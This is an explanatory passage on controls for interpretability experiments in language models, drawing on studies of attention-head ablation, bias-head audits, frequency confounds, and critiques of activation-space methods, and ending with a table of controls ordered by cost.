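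Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, made both comparisons in GPT-2 small, and began by checking that the ablation removed the right thing. Each attention layer in this model has 12 heads, and the layer adds their contributions together:

output = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

Ablating head 3 means setting z₃ to zero. A program that Huang audited instead set one-twelfth of the output's entries to zero, although every head can contribute to those entries. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

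Huang then used the correct method on a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in a short sequence. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 sequences as candidates and tested them on another 100. Ablating a candidate lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for heads in random sets of five and 0.051 for heads in random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind had an average effect as large as the candidates'.

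The heads therefore matter for copying, but their effect may not be specific to it. Ablating them also lowered log-probabilities on addition problems by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the drop on copying. The difference between the two tasks wasn't clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the heads affected copying more than addition (p = 0.001).

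Addition is a weak comparison because GPT-2 small got none of the problems right. An unrelated task that the model does well would be a better test of general damage. Huang's results for random sets are also averages of single-head effects, so they don't show what happens when several heads are missing at once.

General damage to a model can even make an intervention look successful. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits a method that searches for attention heads responsible for social bias and ablates them. The test consists of questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and an answer counts as unfair if it picks a group. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablation reduced the unfair share from 70.8% to 58.2%. But 25 of the ablated model's 80 answers couldn't be classified as fair or unfair, and Alam attributed the apparent improvement to broken output.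 The 58.2% excludes those 25 answers, and counting them as fair would have lowered it to 40%.

Alam also ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers in each model. Among the runs without too much broken output, the unfair share ranged from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama. A single random set, the usual control in this research, could have given a result anywhere in those ranges.

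Ablating the selected heads didn't reduce unfairness in any valid run, but the experiment might not have been able to detect an effect. To check, Alam ablated heads that scored highly for fair answers instead. Across the two models, 21 answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way, so the experiment could detect effects of that size. An analyst who finds that ablating the plural head has no effect needs a similar check, such as ablating a component already known to affect agreement.

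### The analyst blames the wrong confound

Alam's audit also shows why a strong correlation with a confound isn't enough to explain a result. The fairness scores used to select heads correlated strongly with scores based only on the length of the model's answers, at −0.950 across all heads in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Several further correlational checks indicated that the method had found heads for length.

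To test this, Alam kept the heads fixed and wrote prompts that asked for brief or detailed answers. If the heads tracked length, their scores should have followed it within each kind of prompt. The correlation with length ranged from −0.679 for one prompt to +0.224 for another. Length explained 1% of the variation in scores among the brief answers, which averaged ten tokens. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation overall.

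If the plural head's response correlates at −0.95 with log frequency, the analyst is in the position Alam was in before writing the new prompts. An experiment with frequency-balanced nouns separates plurality from frequency, which further correlations can't do. But some confounds are part of a property's definition. An answer in Alam's test must name a social group to count as "unfair", so no choice of prompts could fully separate unfairness from naming a group. Similarly, an analyst can't build a frequency-balanced test for a head that responds to articles, because English has no rare articles.

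Matching on frequency can also suggest the wrong cause. In *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, Xiang (2026) trained small transformers that receive the paragraph number of every token. Attention was weaker between tokens in different paragraphs than between tokens equally far apart in the same paragraph. Xiang identified the 5% of tokens that contributed most to this difference, called them hubs, and blocked attention to them from other paragraphs.

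| Attention blocked across paragraphs | WikiText-2 | OpenWebText | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.481 | −0.305 | −0.772 |
| To hubs | −0.001 | +0.079 | −0.106 |
| To the most common 5% of tokens | −0.008 | +0.076 | −0.111 |
| To as many random tokens as there are hubs | −0.468 | −0.296 | −0.762 |
| To random tokens, removing as many token pairs as for hubs | −0.090 | +0.034 | −0.219 |

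Negative values mean a dip in attention across paragraphs. Blocking common tokens had almost the same effect as blocking hubs, while blocking the same number of random tokens did very little. But common tokens take part in many more pairs, so blocking them removes much more attention, and this comparison can't establish that common tokens themselves cause the dip. When Xiang removed the same number of pairs using random tokens, 81% of the dip disappeared in WikiText-2 and 72% in the code, and in OpenWebText the dip reversed. The identity of the tokens added only 14 to 18 percentage points. Xiang calls this analysis exploratory, but matching the number of pairs removed is useful for any ablation that involves common words.

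### Whether controls are enough

Some researchers doubt that controls can fix methods that analyse each layer's activations in isolation. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that such methods are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model, meaning the features that the model's own computations use.

One of its examples is a model that computes something from two numbers, *x* and *y*. In the data, the points (*x*, *y*) always lie on a complicated curve, but the model's computation doesn't use that relationship. The curve still appears in the activations, so an analyst may wrongly conclude that the model has learned it. The frequency direction in the embeddings could be a pattern of this kind.

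In another example, the objects are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and the model's later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four features will instead learn one for each combination of colour and shape, because each object then activates one feature instead of two. Rebalancing can't fix this, since the autoencoder would do the same if all four objects were equally common. The post recommends using information from several layers at once, or analysing the weights directly. It also reports that the features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on its training text.

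The opposing view is that an analyst can test features after finding them. If changing a feature alters the model's output as predicted, and the method doesn't find equally good features in random networks or for random labels, the feature probably belongs to the model. Kantamneni and colleagues add that a method should do better than strong alternatives on a real task, a standard that led them to revise one of their own results. On 60 datasets, probes that combined autoencoder features from all the tokens in a text beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When the researchers also gave the ordinary probes a way to combine tokens, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

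Causal tests can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that changing activations along a chosen direction can have the intended effect on a model's output even when the interpretation is wrong. In a constructed example, plural nouns differ from singular ones by 2 units along a direction *a*, which later layers ignore. Later layers do use a perpendicular direction *b*, but *b* doesn't vary with number. The analyst picks the direction halfway between them,

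v = (a + b) / √2

and gives a singular noun the plural's position along *v*. The two nouns differ by √2 along *v*, so this adds √2 × v = a + b to the activations. The noun has moved 1 unit along *b*, the verb changes, and the analyst concludes that the model reads number from *v*. In ordinary text, number never affects *b*. Replacing all of the noun's activations at that layer would add only 2*a* and change nothing, so an effect that is larger for one direction than for the whole set is a warning sign.

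In a comment thread on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a commenter defending the post agrees that its argument isn't conclusive. How much the objection matters depends on what an analyst claims. If the claim is only that the model uses a particular head to choose plural verbs, well-controlled causal tests can settle it, although other heads might be able to do the same job. The objection is much stronger if the analyst claims to have found the features into which the model divides a layer. Ablating a "blue square" feature would change the output whether the model represents blue squares as one thing or represents colour and shape separately, and none of the controls above would distinguish the two cases.

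### An order of controls by cost

The exact order depends on the size of the model and on how much text the analyst already has.

| Control | Error it can catch | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the classes from token counts or the last token | A token detector | No language model |
| Train the probe on random labels | Memorization by the probe | One more probe |
| Repeat the test on another dataset | An interpretation that is too broad | New text |
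| Balance token frequency, and compare with random subsamples | A probe-set artefact | New text and a repeated analysis |
| Write prompts that separate other confounds | Blaming the wrong confound | New prompts |
| Ablate many matched random sets, and test other tasks | General damage | Many runs of the model |
| Repeat the method on a random network | Structure that needs no training | A new probe or autoencoder |
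| Retrain on a balanced corpus | A frequency-driven mechanism mistaken for a robust one | Several new models |

For a small model, the controls above the last two rows of the table take little compute. Huang's whole analysis of GPT-2 small, including the 1,000 draws for each control, took 199 seconds on a laptop processor. The random-network test also takes little compute for a linear probe, but for an autoencoder it can take as much as the original training. Retraining the language model makes sense only for a finding that has passed the other tests.
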